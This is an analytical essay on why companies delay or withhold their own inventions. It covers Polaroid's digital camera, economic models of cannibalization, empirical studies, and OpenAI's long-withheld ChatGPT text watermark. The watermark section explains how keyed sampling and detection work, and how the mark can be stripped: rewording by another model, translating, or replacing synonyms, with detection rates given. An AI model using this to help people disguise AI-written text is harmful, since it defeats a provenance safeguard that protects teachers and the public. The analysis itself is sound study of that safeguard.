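### Polaroid's megapixel camera

Polaroid sold instant photography, in which the print develops by itself within minutes. It had this market almost to itself. Kodak entered in 1976, lost a patent case and paid Polaroid $925 million in damages in 1991. That year Polaroid's sales reached a record $3 billion.

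Polaroid spent heavily on digital imaging. According to *Polaroid*, a 2009 lecture at MIT by Davies, the company formed a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging took more than 40% of its research budget by 1989 and 66% by 1996. Kodak's share was about a third from the early 1980s. Yet in 1997 Polaroid still got over 90% of its revenue from established products.

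Polaroid's engineers had a prototype camera with more than a million pixels by 1991, according to the blog post *Poloroid Redux* (2009), or by 1992, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*. The blog post claims that the prototype offered far better performance for its price than most other products on the market. Kodak's first professional digital camera, with 1.3 million pixels, cost at least $20,000 at the time. Polaroid announced its camera, the PDC-2000, in March 1996. It recorded pictures of up to 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, and Davies puts its price at roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

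Technical immaturity may explain part of the four- or five-year delay, because Polaroid still had to turn a prototype into a product and had little experience of making electronics cheaply. Digitalkameramuseum attributes the delay to management "and several other reasons", which it doesn't list.

Polaroid took longer than Kodak to sell a megapixel camera, but fear of losing film sales explains its delay less well than Kodak's. Such a camera competed mostly with 35-millimeter film, which was not Polaroid's main business. Few buyers of a $3,000 camera would otherwise have spent the money on instant film, so c in the formula should have been low. It wasn't zero, because both products appealed to people who wanted to see their pictures at once.

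### A belief about where profit comes from

Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, a case study of Polaroid's response to digital imaging, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on protecting film. Earlier researchers had argued that established firms struggle with radical new technology because they tend to learn only things close to what they already know. Tripsas and Gavetti added the managers' understanding of the world, which they think determines where a company looks for new ideas and therefore what it becomes good at.

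Polaroid's managers believed that large, long-term research projects led to great products and that great products created their own markets, so they were willing to pay for sensors and laboratories. But they also believed in selling cameras cheaply and making the money on film. "In the photographic business, all the money is in the software," one of them said, meaning the film. A digital camera had no film, so they could not see how it would make a profit. As a result, the company did not learn to manufacture electronics cheaply, develop new products quickly or sell them through new kinds of shops.

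Polaroid had good reason at first to believe that its profits should come from film. *Poloroid Redux* says that the company initially made money on both cameras and film, then cut camera prices and raised film prices, with great success. George Eastman had done a similar calculation at Kodak, but he had counted how many rolls a camera would use in its lifetime. By the 1990s Polaroid's managers seem to have assumed that photography always worked this way.

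A manager who joined the digital group from outside remembered arguing for five years with senior executives who looked down on a 38% margin. Their answer was "Why 38 percent? I can get 70 percent on film." If they were trying to protect revenue, as this suggests, comparing percentages was a poor way to do it. Suppose a pack of film sold for $10, an invented price, and earned $7. A $3,000 camera at a 38% margin would earn $1,140, as much as about 160 packs, or sixteen years of film for a family that used ten packs a year. A manager who wanted to protect profit would have asked how many packs each camera would replace.

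A manager who is protecting revenue thinks the new product could make money but would cost the company more in lost sales of the old one. A manager with Polaroid's belief thinks the new product can't make money at all without a consumable. The two should disagree about a camera for people who never bought the firm's film, since the manager protecting revenue has no reason to refuse it. They should also disagree once the old product is declining anyway, because there is less revenue to protect but the belief about consumables can survive.

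Polaroid kept its model of selling consumables. In 2001, with film sales falling, chief executive Gary DiCamillo announced two new printing technologies that would use special paper or ribbon. "There’s very little profit in selling cameras," he said, according to InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*. He expected the profit in digital imaging to come from consumables and infrastructure.

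DiCamillo was largely right about cameras. Polaroid was by then second to Sony in digital camera sales, yet it went bankrupt a few months later. Antonio Perez of Kodak later called digital cameras a "crappy business". So it isn't clear that Polaroid's belief was a mistake, or that selling the megapixel camera in 1992 would have saved the company. But DiCamillo was wrong to expect that people would keep printing their pictures.

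From outside, the belief that all the profit is in film looks almost the same as the wish to protect film revenue. Either can keep a working digital camera off the market for years, and in either case the managers will explain that the company makes its money on film. The two can also exist together. Zelten (2002) was a Polaroid engineer who always worked in electronic imaging. In *Digital Photography and the Dynamics of Technology Innovation*, he wrote that film paid for his projects and that others in the company often saw him and his colleagues as an unwelcome sign of "the threat to come". People are also quick to believe what suits them, and a manager whose career depends on film has little reason to question whether all the profit is there.

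New managers or a successful rival can correct a company's mistaken belief about a new product, but a company that has correctly calculated that the product will reduce its profit needs a different incentive to sell it.

A similar belief may have affected Kodak's decision on Sasson and Hills's camera in 1989. If the marketing department judged every product by film's returns, it might have refused the camera without working out how little film the camera would replace, although Sasson says the department gave lost film sales as its reason. The belief gives no reason to turn down Waybright's print service, which would have sold a consumable, so the best explanation for that refusal is still that Kodak was protecting its revenue.

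### The three companies compared

| Company | Revenue at risk | First digital camera on general sale | Other businesses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | Film supplied most of the profit | 1991 | Drugs and chemicals, both given up by the mid-1990s; medical equipment until 2007; later printers | Bankrupt in January 2012 |
| Fujifilm | 54% to 60% of sales and up to 70% of profit, around 2000 | 1989 | Health care, display materials, printing systems, documents, cosmetics | Survived, with most sales outside photography |
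| Polaroid | Over 90% of revenue from established products, 1997 | 1996 | Very little outside imaging | Bankrupt in October 2001 |

Fujifilm differed most clearly from Kodak and Polaroid in having other large businesses when film collapsed. Konica Minolta, which gave up film and cameras in 2006 and carried on with other products, fits the same pattern. The companies that sold digital cameras earlier did better, but Fujifilm was only two years ahead of Kodak and sold very few of its first model. Fujifilm, Kodak and Polaroid were each among the leading sellers of digital cameras at some point, but none supported itself for long by selling them.

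Comparing three companies can't show why only Fujifilm avoided bankruptcy, because any trait unique to Fujifilm, such as being Japanese, fits that outcome equally well. The companies also differed greatly in size. By Vinokurova and Kapoor's figures, Polaroid had 21,000 employees at its peak and Fujifilm 81,000, while Kodak had more than 145,000 in the 1980s. Polaroid failed at about the time world film sales peaked, so its bankruptcy can't have had quite the same cause as Kodak's. It reportedly listed $1.81 billion in assets against $948 million in debt, which suggests that it ran out of cash while it still had assets to sell.

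Tellier (2024), in *Is Kodak's collapse a closed case?*, warns that researchers can reason in circles when they use case studies to illustrate their theories. This objection applies to the work on Fujifilm and Polaroid. Shibata and his co-authors developed their idea of persistence partly from Fujifilm's success, so that success can't also count as a test of it. Tripsas and Gavetti studied only Polaroid, whose digital business was already in trouble. Testing their explanation properly would require recording what managers believed at many companies before anyone knew which would fail.

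## What economic research says about firms that hold back their own inventions

More than a decade before Sasson built his camera, economists were studying the kind of problem Kodak would face. They compared how much the same invention would be worth to a company that already has a profitable product and to a newcomer without one. If it is worth less to the established company, that company has a reason to neglect it, even if it works well.

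### Arrow's monopolist

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) considers an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce. It assumes a monopolist that faces no competition in either production or invention. To that monopolist, the invention is worth the increase in its profit. Arrow compared this with what the same invention is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, where firms sell at cost and there are no profits to lose.

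Suppose that 100 − p people will buy a product priced at p dollars, and that each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. An invention then cuts the cost to $10 a unit. The best price is now $55, which sells 45 units and earns $2,025, so the monopolist gains $1,625. The outside inventor could charge the competitive firms a royalty of $45 a unit and collect the whole $2,025. The difference is the $400 the monopolist was already earning.

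That invention is "drastic", meaning that the new monopoly price is below the old cost, so nobody can compete by using the old method. If a more modest invention cut the cost only to $50, the monopolist would earn $625, a gain of $225. The outside inventor could charge a royalty of at most $10, because firms would otherwise go back to the old method, and would collect $400 on 40 units. The monopolist's gain is 80% of the outsider's for the drastic invention but only 56% for the modest one. Arrow proved that this pattern is general, so the monopolist's relative disadvantage is greatest for small improvements, even though the gap in dollars grows with the size of the invention, up to a maximum of P.

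In Arrow's model, a monopolist gains something from every invention, so although it spends too little on research, it has no reason to refuse a cheaper production method offered for free. An incumbent refuses a finished invention only if adopting it would lower its profit, as a digital camera could when it earned a tenth of what film did.

Gilbert (2006) warns in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, that Arrow's conclusion does not carry over directly to new products. The digital camera was a new product, not a cheaper way of making film. A company that owns both the old product and the new one can sell them to different customers at different prices, which a newcomer with one product can't do. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist gains more from the new product than a newcomer competing with the old one would, provided the new product is better.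 Kodak was in roughly this position in the early 1990s, when it sold $20,000 digital cameras to newspapers and film to families. The advantage disappears once the new product makes the old one obsolete, as eventually happened to film.

### When a rival can invent it too

In Kenneth Arrow's model, a monopolist can safely delay an invention because no other firm will bring it out. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whichever firm spends more on research is certain to get it.

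If the newcomer wins the patent on the modest invention, it earns $400 by selling at just under $60, and the incumbent, whose costs are $60, earns nothing. If the incumbent wins, it earns $625. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $625 for the patent and the newcomer only up to $400, so the incumbent will outspend the newcomer to keep it out. For the drastic invention, both would pay up to $2,025.

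An incumbent that wins such a patent doesn't have to use it. Suppose an invention lowers the cost by $1, to $59. Using it would add about $20 to the incumbent's profit, but a newcomer with the patent could take away all of its existing $400 profit. If refitting the factory cost more than $20, the incumbent would do best to own the patent and not use it. A large research budget and many patents are therefore poor evidence that a company intends to sell what it invents.

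The result depends on strong assumptions, which Gilbert lists. One is that the patent is the only way into the market. This was never true of digital cameras, since any company could buy a sensor and build a camera around it, so Kodak could not have kept others out by inventing first. Another assumption is that the newcomer can't sell its patent to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if it can, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the patent race.

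Jennifer Reinganum challenged the assumption that the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win. In her 1983 model, spending more only raises a firm's chance of success in any given period. The incumbent keeps its old profit until some firm succeeds, so spending more may only end that profit sooner. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concludes that the incumbent will invest less than a challenger and will patent the innovation "less often than not". Gilbert's survey limits this result to drastic inventions and some lesser ones. When the old technology is a close substitute for the new, he finds plausible cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the newcomer.

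A simplified version puts the three results together. Let q be the chance that a rival will succeed if the incumbent doesn't. Without the invention, the incumbent keeps its old profit P only if the rival fails, so the invention is worth

P′ − (1 − q)P.

| Value of the invention | Modest (cost falls to $50) | Drastic (cost falls to $10) |
|---|---|---|
| To a newcomer | $400 | $2,025 |
| To the incumbent, if no rival can succeed (q = 0) | $225 | $1,625 |
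| To the incumbent, if a rival has an even chance (q = 0.5) | $425 | $1,825 |
| To the incumbent, if a rival is sure to succeed (q = 1) | $625 | $2,025 |

Arrow assumes that a rival has no chance of succeeding (q = 0), and Gilbert and Newbery assume that a rival is certain to succeed (q = 1). Between these extremes, the incumbent values the drastic invention less than the newcomer does, as Reinganum argued. It values the modest invention more than the newcomer does once q exceeds about 0.44. The economists disagree more about how likely a rival is to succeed than about how incumbents behave.

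### A rule for a single product

The first section's formula, D − cF, left rivals out. Putting them in gives a rule that a manager could use for a finished product. Suppose the new product earns n per buyer and the old one earned m. A share d of the buyers come from the company's own old product, and a share r of those would soon have left for a rival anyway. The company loses m only on the buyers who would have stayed, so its net gain per buyer is

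n − d(1 − r)m.

With invented values of n = 10, m = 50 and d = 0.9, the company loses 35 per buyer if none of them would have left for a rival anyway (r = 0). If nine in ten would have left (r = 0.9), it gains 5.5 per buyer. The company gains when r is above 1 − n/(dm), which is about 0.78 here.

Protecting existing revenue can explain a company's refusal to sell a new product only if a newcomer would gain from selling it while the company itself would lose overall.

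Larry Matteson's estimate implies that Kodak would have earned at most a tenth as much profit from a digital customer as from a film customer. Kodak's share of the film market suggests that about 80% of the people who bought its digital camera would have been its own film customers. On those figures, the camera would have increased Kodak's profit only if at least seven in eight of those film customers (about 88%) were about to leave anyway. Fujifilm had at most 18% of the American market, so its threshold there was no higher than 44%. Two companies with the same camera and the same forecast could therefore both have been right to make opposite decisions.

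The values also change together over time. Rivals that enter the market raise r, which makes the new product more attractive to the incumbent, but they also push down prices, which reduces n. If n falls from 10 to 4 while r rises to 0.9, the gain of 5.5 becomes a loss of 0.5. An incumbent that waits for proof that its customers are leaving may find that the new business is no longer worth having. A newcomer can take advantage of this. *Disruptive Timing* models when each side should move and finds that the entrant can delay or prevent the incumbent's response by choosing when to enter.

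### The rule for a safety method

Unlike a camera, a safety method may give much of its benefit to people who are not customers, such as the targets of a fraud that an AI system refuses to help with. Some users may also prefer a product without the method and switch to a rival that offers one.

Suppose the developer earns m from each existing user. The method brings it a benefit b per user, perhaps through fewer lawsuits or a better reputation, and costs k per user to run. A share s of users leave because of it. The developer's net gain per existing user is roughly

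b − k − sm.

If m = 50, b = 2, k = 1 and s = 0.1, the developer loses 4 per user by adopting the method. It would adopt the method voluntarily only if fewer than 2% of users left. Suppose the method also prevents harm worth 10 per user to other people. That benefit is larger than the developer's loss, but the developer does not count it.

Now suppose the 10% of users who leave are made up of 9% who go to a rival and 1% who give up such products altogether. If every rival had to use the method, only the 1% would leave, and each developer would gain 0.5 per user. But if there are two developers of equal size and only one adopts the method, that developer loses 4 per user. The other gains 4.5 per user from the customers who switch to it, compared with the 0.5 it would gain by adopting the method too. Each developer therefore does better without the method whatever the other does, although both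 would be better off if both used it.

A requirement on all rivals changes the result because users have nowhere else to go. Gaps make it less effective. If 5% of users could move to a supplier that the rule did not cover, each developer would lose 2 per user. A requirement may also reduce b, because a company can't win cautious customers by being safer than its rivals if they all use the same method. If winning those customers made up half of b, each developer would lose 0.5 per user even with no gaps. Developers might then lobby against the rule, even though they would lose far less under it than by acting alone.

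Competition doesn't discourage every safety method. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that firms innovate when they can win or keep profitable sales by offering customers something better. A method that stops an AI agent from deleting its user's files is such an improvement, and rivals would have to copy it. The problem is with methods that benefit people other than the customer. Shapiro also points out that customers who rarely switch give a firm less reason to innovate. For safety methods, loyal users have the opposite effect because they keep s small. A dominant developer can afford a costly safety method more easily than a struggling one, but it may not choose to.

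Arrow expected firms to do too little research because they capture only part of its value, and he thought governments or other bodies outside the profit system should pay for more. Public money could produce safety methods that no company would fund, but it would not make a developer use them, because most of the loss in the example comes from users leaving rather than from research costs.

### What researchers have measured

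The best estimate of how much cannibalization, the loss of existing sales to a firm's own new product, delays established firms comes from the hard disk drive industry. Drives shrank from 14 inches to 2.5 inches over five generations, and each change brought in new manufacturers and drove out old ones. Only about half of the established firms moved to a new generation, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers to cannibalization.

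In the 2013 working version of his paper, Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, using 1,378 yearly records of firms' prices, sales and histories from an annual industry report. He estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other and what the drives cost to make, and he inferred how much firms expected to spend on switching from when they switched. He then simulated an industry in which each incumbent was split into two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. In the simulation, the average gap between the shares of newcomers and incumbents making the new drives fell from 10.3 percentage points to 5.3.

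In a simulation where firms ignored the chance to get in ahead of their rivals, the gap widened to 16.5 points, so Gilbert and Newbery's motive was real but too weak to cancel the replacement effect. Incumbents also had only a short time to switch. An incumbent's estimated probability of adopting the new drives peaked at 37% a year in 1988, then dropped to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making them and another would have earned too little.

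Igami's estimates assume that firms look ahead and calculate correctly. If managers stayed with old drives out of habit or a mistaken belief about profits, his estimate of cannibalization could include some of that effect. He found that switching cost incumbents less than half of what it cost newcomers, but the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, most of which they could recover by leaving. Igami concedes that without this entry cost, newcomers may have been better at innovation itself, so the comparison does not rule out that incumbents were worse at it.

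In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) reports a field study of firms that made photolithographic alignment equipment, which positions the patterns that form the circuits on a chip. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, as economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit a radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than newcomers' research. Henderson warns that looking only at incentives will give misleading results if firms also differ in ability. The established firms in her study were trying to innovate but did it badly, so a late product does not by itself show that a company held it back.

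In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tracked more than 16,000 drug projects begun by over 4,000 companies and looked at what happened to a project when a larger firm bought the company that had started it. Acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to show signs of continued development in a given year if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same condition in the same way. Before the purchases, projects with and without this overlap had developed at similar rates.

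The drop was concentrated where the buyer had the most to lose, because it had few competitors or a patent with many years left. Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. The result held for companies with only one drug, which counts against the idea that buyers were picking the best of several projects and dropping the rest. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before, which counts against the idea that buyers wanted the scientists. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to shut a project down. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which buyers had to notify the antitrust authorities, which suggests that some buyers were avoiding review.

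The study by Cunningham and colleagues is the strongest evidence that companies sometimes end promising work to protect an existing product. However, it covers inventions that firms bought, and firms may treat projects they started themselves differently. The researchers also had to infer most terminations from a lack of activity, because companies reported ending only 14% of the projects.

In 1998 the marketing researchers Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis reported, from a survey of managers in three high-technology industries, that a firm's willingness to cannibalize its own products predicted radical innovation better than its size did. *Unraveling willingness to cannibalize* later divided this willingness into three parts and found, in small and medium-sized Dutch companies, that two of them were associated with more radical products. The pattern may not hold everywhere. AMA's *Cannibalizing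 Your Product Line Can Actually Be an Effective Marketing Strategy* summarizes a study that found a link for Western firms, but for Chinese firms only when they also competed on low cost.

These surveys are weaker evidence than the drug and disk drive studies. A manager whose company has just replaced its best-selling product will naturally describe the company as willing to replace its products, so the attitude may be as much a result of the innovation as a cause of it. A correlation also doesn't show that a reluctant company would have done better by changing its mind, because reluctance is the profitable choice when r is low enough.

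### From an industry to one company

Even a well-measured effect across an industry is weak evidence of why one company dropped one product. Most drug projects fail regardless of who owns them. In the drug study, about 71% of acquired projects showed no further development after the purchase, and the figure was 14.9 percentage points higher for overlapping projects than for the others. If 71% is the normal rate, about 86 in 100 overlapping projects ended, and 71 of those would have ended anyway. If nothing else is known about an overlapping drug that a buyer dropped, the chance that the overlap was responsible is therefore about 17%.

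Igami's 57% is a share of the average gap between two groups of firms, so it isn't the probability that a particular late manufacturer was held back by its old drives. Some firms may have been late almost entirely because of their old drives, and others because they had trouble making the new ones work.

The studies are more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for. In the drug industry, projects were most at risk when the owner had a valuable product to protect and little competition. Kodak in 1989 fits that description, which makes Sasson's account of the refusal to sell his second camera more believable, but a company can have a motive and still act for another reason. An investigator could look for more specific evidence in the form of an estimate, made at the time, of how many film customers the camera would take and how many of them Kodak expected to lose anyway. No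 account of the 1989 decision includes such an estimate.

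## OpenAI's unreleased watermark for ChatGPT text

OpenAI developed a watermark as a safety method for its chatbot, ChatGPT. The watermark was a hidden statistical pattern in ChatGPT's choice of words that would let a detector recognize its writing. To estimate how many users it might lose by adopting the watermark, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI held the watermark back and didn't announce one for ChatGPT text until October 2026, after the European Union (EU) had made marking compulsory.

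### How a secret key marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the developer's software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Watermarking replaces this random draw with one that only looks random.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out a way to watermark ChatGPT's text during a leave at OpenAI that began in 2022. He was best known for his work on quantum computers. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the way to make progress on AI safety was to start with "a problem that is more annoying than existential".

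Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "grey" and "overcast" equal probability as the next word. (The words come from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which explains a similar method.) A cryptographic function combines a secret key with the last few words and gives each candidate a number between 0 and 1, say 0.83 for "grey" and 0.31 for "overcast". Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022) that the software can then pick the candidate with the higher number. The numbers change with the preceding words, so "overcast" is still chosen about half the time, and a reader without the key doesn't notice the watermark.

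The detector needs only the text and the key. It works out the number for each word in the text and adds them up. A person writing without the key picks words whose numbers average 1/2. The watermark always takes the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. After n such choices the expected totals are n/2 and 2n/3. The gap grows in proportion to n, but the chance variation in an unmarked text's total grows only with the square root of n. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is

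(2n/3 − n/2) / √(n/12) = √(n/3).

| Choices between two equally likely words | Average total, unmarked | Average total, marked | Gap in standard deviations | Marked texts caught if 1% of unmarked texts are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 34% |
| 27 | 13.5 | 18 | 3 | 80% |
| 48 | 24 | 32 | 4 | 98% |
| 108 | 54 | 72 | 6 | Over 99.9% |

Real text needs to be longer than this because most choices are less even. If p is a word's probability and r is its number, the standard form of the scheme picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), so each word is picked exactly as often as its probability requires. When one word has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the picked word's number averages only about 0.56. A text made up of such choices would need to be nearly seven times as long to produce the same gap. After "2 + 2 =" there is effectively only one possible word, so the scheme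 can't mark the choice. Aaronson said that in practice a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

The scheme changes only the source of the randomness, not the model's probabilities, so it should not make the writing worse. OpenAI could also have stored everything ChatGPT wrote and looked up suspicious texts later. Aaronson thought that would raise serious privacy concerns, because the results might reveal how other people had used the model.

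### What OpenAI built and what it decided

By the time of Aaronson's lecture, an OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype. Aaronson hoped OpenAI would include it in future releases. A student in the audience asked him to hold off until May 2026, after graduation.

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been debating the watermarking tool internally for about two years. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the tool had been ready for about a year, and one person familiar with the project said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The Journal, which had seen internal documents, reported that the watermark was 99.9% effective and that OpenAI's tests had found no loss of quality in ChatGPT's answers.

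OpenAI has not published the exact rule its watermark used to pick words, the length of the texts it tested or how often the detector flagged unmarked text. Without these details, the 99.9% figure could mean that the detector caught 999 of every 1,000 marked texts, or that it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 unmarked ones. Aaronson has used a similar figure in the second sense, writing of more than 99.9% confidence that a document came from ChatGPT.

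The Journal also reported on two surveys from April 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2024). In one, people around the world supported a tool to detect AI writing by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and its competitors did not. The people who wanted detection and the people who might leave were largely different groups. The previous section's rule for a safety method describes this situation.

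OpenAI responded on the day of the Journal's story by adding a note to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), an earlier post about identifying AI images. The company called the watermark "highly accurate" and said it was still considering it. It gave several reasons for caution but did not mention the survey or the risk of losing users.

### The objections that had nothing to do with losing users

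OpenAI's main technical objection was that people could remove the mark. The detector could handle small edits and some paraphrasing, but not a text that another AI model had completely reworded. Aaronson had conceded this in 2022. He later described an even simpler method in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025). A student could ask ChatGPT for a term paper in French and put it through Google Translate, which would choose every English word without the key.

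Even if determined cheats can remove a watermark, it may still catch careless ones, and most people who paste in a chatbot's answer probably don't bother to disguise it. But Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools may create false confidence in content that passes as genuine.

False accusations are a serious problem even with an accurate detector. If teachers checked ten million essays that students had written without AI, and the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000, 10,000 innocent students could be accused. OpenAI made the same point about large volumes of text in its 2024 note. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more of the shorter marked texts. In the two-word example, catching half of the marked texts takes about 29 choices if the detector wrongly flags one text in 1,000, and about 68 if it wrongly flags one in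 a million. A teacher may therefore get very few false alarms with a detector that still works on a long essay, but not with one that works on a paragraph.

A stricter threshold doesn't help a student who did nothing wrong but whose text does carry the mark. OpenAI worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use ChatGPT as a writing aid because English is not their first language. According to Anthropic's explanation of its own watermark, if its chatbot Claude only corrects a person's grammar, there may be too few changes for the detector to notice, but a translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude generated every word. A detector would therefore flag someone who wrote an essay in Spanish and had a chatbot translate it, but miss a cheat who had the chatbot write the essay in French and then translated it elsewhere.

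OpenAI had already tried a different kind of detector, a classifier that judged whether a text looked like AI writing. ACS reports that OpenAI shelved it in 2023 because of its low accuracy. That experience would have given the company a good reason to be careful with a second detector, whatever its users thought.

### Google's watermark

Google DeepMind developed a watermark that Aaronson calls "extremely similar" to his proposal and published the method, SynthID-Text, in Nature in 2024. According to Anthropic, which uses a version of it, Google DeepMind watermarked some of the answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and compared how often people gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared the two kinds of answer side by side saw no difference in quality.

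Google deployed its watermark in Gemini before the EU's marking rules took effect, although the objections to OpenAI's watermark also applied to Google's. Anyone could get around it by having another model reword the text, and Gemini also has users who write in a second language.

The ratings are good evidence about quality, since a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer. But OpenAI's survey was about whether people would still use the chatbot after learning that a teacher or employer could identify its writing, and the ratings don't measure that.

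Google also kept that risk small by limiting access to the detector. Aaronson complains that Google has been "stingy" with it, so the watermark is of limited use to colleagues who want to know whether students are cheating. A student has little reason to leave Gemini over a watermark the professor can't check. Google's decision was therefore less of a sacrifice than it first appears, but OpenAI could have released its watermark on the same terms.

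ChatGPT was the leading chatbot and OpenAI's most important product, while Google earned most of its money from advertising. Google had similar technology and less to lose from using it, as Texas Instruments did in the 1970s. But Google released its version, which Texas Instruments had not done, and this suggests that text watermarking was ready for at least limited use.

### What the EU requires and what OpenAI has released

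Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The Act allows a transition period for systems already on the market. About 190 organizations have signed a code of practice on how to comply, and ACS lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules. Very short texts are exempt.

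California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is much narrower. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text. Legislators later moved its start date to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's.

OpenAI first watermarked the formats that are harder to rewrite. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), its running account of the work, lists watermarks for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. On October 5 OpenAI announced textGrain, its watermark for text, five months after the student who wanted to graduate first had done so. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reports that textGrain would apply to users on every plan in the EU.

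Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI said it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the coming weeks", so the rollout should have been well under way by December. OpenAI has not said which ChatGPT text is eligible. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. Businesses anywhere in the world that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for some of those models. Anyone can use OpenAI's tool for checking images and audio, but only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the one for text.

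Unlike Aaronson's scheme, textGrain leaves part of each choice to chance. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the difference in a Chinese science newspaper article, 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Some keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and an equal number lower it to 30%, so over all keys each word still comes up half the time. An even choice between two words contains one bit of randomness and a 70/30 choice contains about 0.88 bits, so the key uses about 12% of the randomness. OpenAI limits how much the key may use.

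The drawback is a weaker signal, because the word that the key favors now appears 70% of the time instead of always. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that, in their basic model, heavy editing hides textGrain sooner than it hides Aaronson's mark. As a rough illustration that leaves out constant factors, suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model's top choice for each had a 90% probability. The best possible detector could still find Aaronson's mark if about 3% of the marked tokens survived, but would need about 10% for textGrain. The theorems describe what happens as texts grow longer and longer, so the exact percentages mean little for a text as short as a school essay.

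In OpenAI's own tests, ordinary editing quickly weakened the watermark. In one test, a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake found the watermark in 92% of passages of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced that to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. One reason for the steep drop is that changing a word also changes the numbers for the words after it. If each number depended on a run of three words, changing a quarter of the words at random would leave 0.75³, or 42%, of the runs intact.

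OpenAI says textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Other developers are still improving their own watermarks. On December 2, 2026, the French company Mistral published a watermark from the same family as Aaronson's. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that Mistral's detector finds 91% to 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones.

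### Would OpenAI have released it without the survey?

Fear that people would remove the watermark was probably not enough to stop OpenAI from releasing it. OpenAI kept developing it after Aaronson pointed out the problem, and Google released a watermark that can also be removed. OpenAI's textGrain can be removed too, but this is weaker evidence, because by 2026 OpenAI had a legal duty to mark text and may have released something it still considered unsatisfactory. Its October announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

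The risks to innocent students and non-native writers are better reasons for delay, but they come almost entirely from the detector, because a watermark can't lead to an accusation if nobody can check for it. OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text in 2023 and let only researchers check it, as it now does in the EU. Teachers would have gained little, but researchers could have looked for mass-produced propaganda, one of the uses Aaronson had in mind, and measured how often the detector flagged non-native writers. If these risks had been OpenAI's only concern, it would more likely have released the watermark with restrictions than withheld it.

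Direct evidence also shows that OpenAI was worried about how users would react. According to The Verge Today, the Journal reported that some employees wanted to try methods that were "potentially less controversial among users but unproven". A company that held the watermark back only because it was unreliable would have no reason to prefer something unproven. Aaronson says OpenAI was worried, "among other things", that customers would hate the watermark and leave for a competitor. Like Steve Sasson at Kodak, he is explaining why his employer didn't use his own invention, so he may underrate the other reasons. His account is still easier to trust than Sasson's account of 1989, because reporters saw internal documents from the time that support it. Those documents show that OpenAI measured the risk of losing users, but as far as is publicly known, they don't show an executive rejecting the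 watermark because of that risk.

The ethical and commercial reasons also overlap. Some of the users who said they would use ChatGPT less were presumably among the 69% who expected false accusations. A manager who read the survey could have worried about both treating those users unfairly and losing them, and might not have known which worry mattered more.

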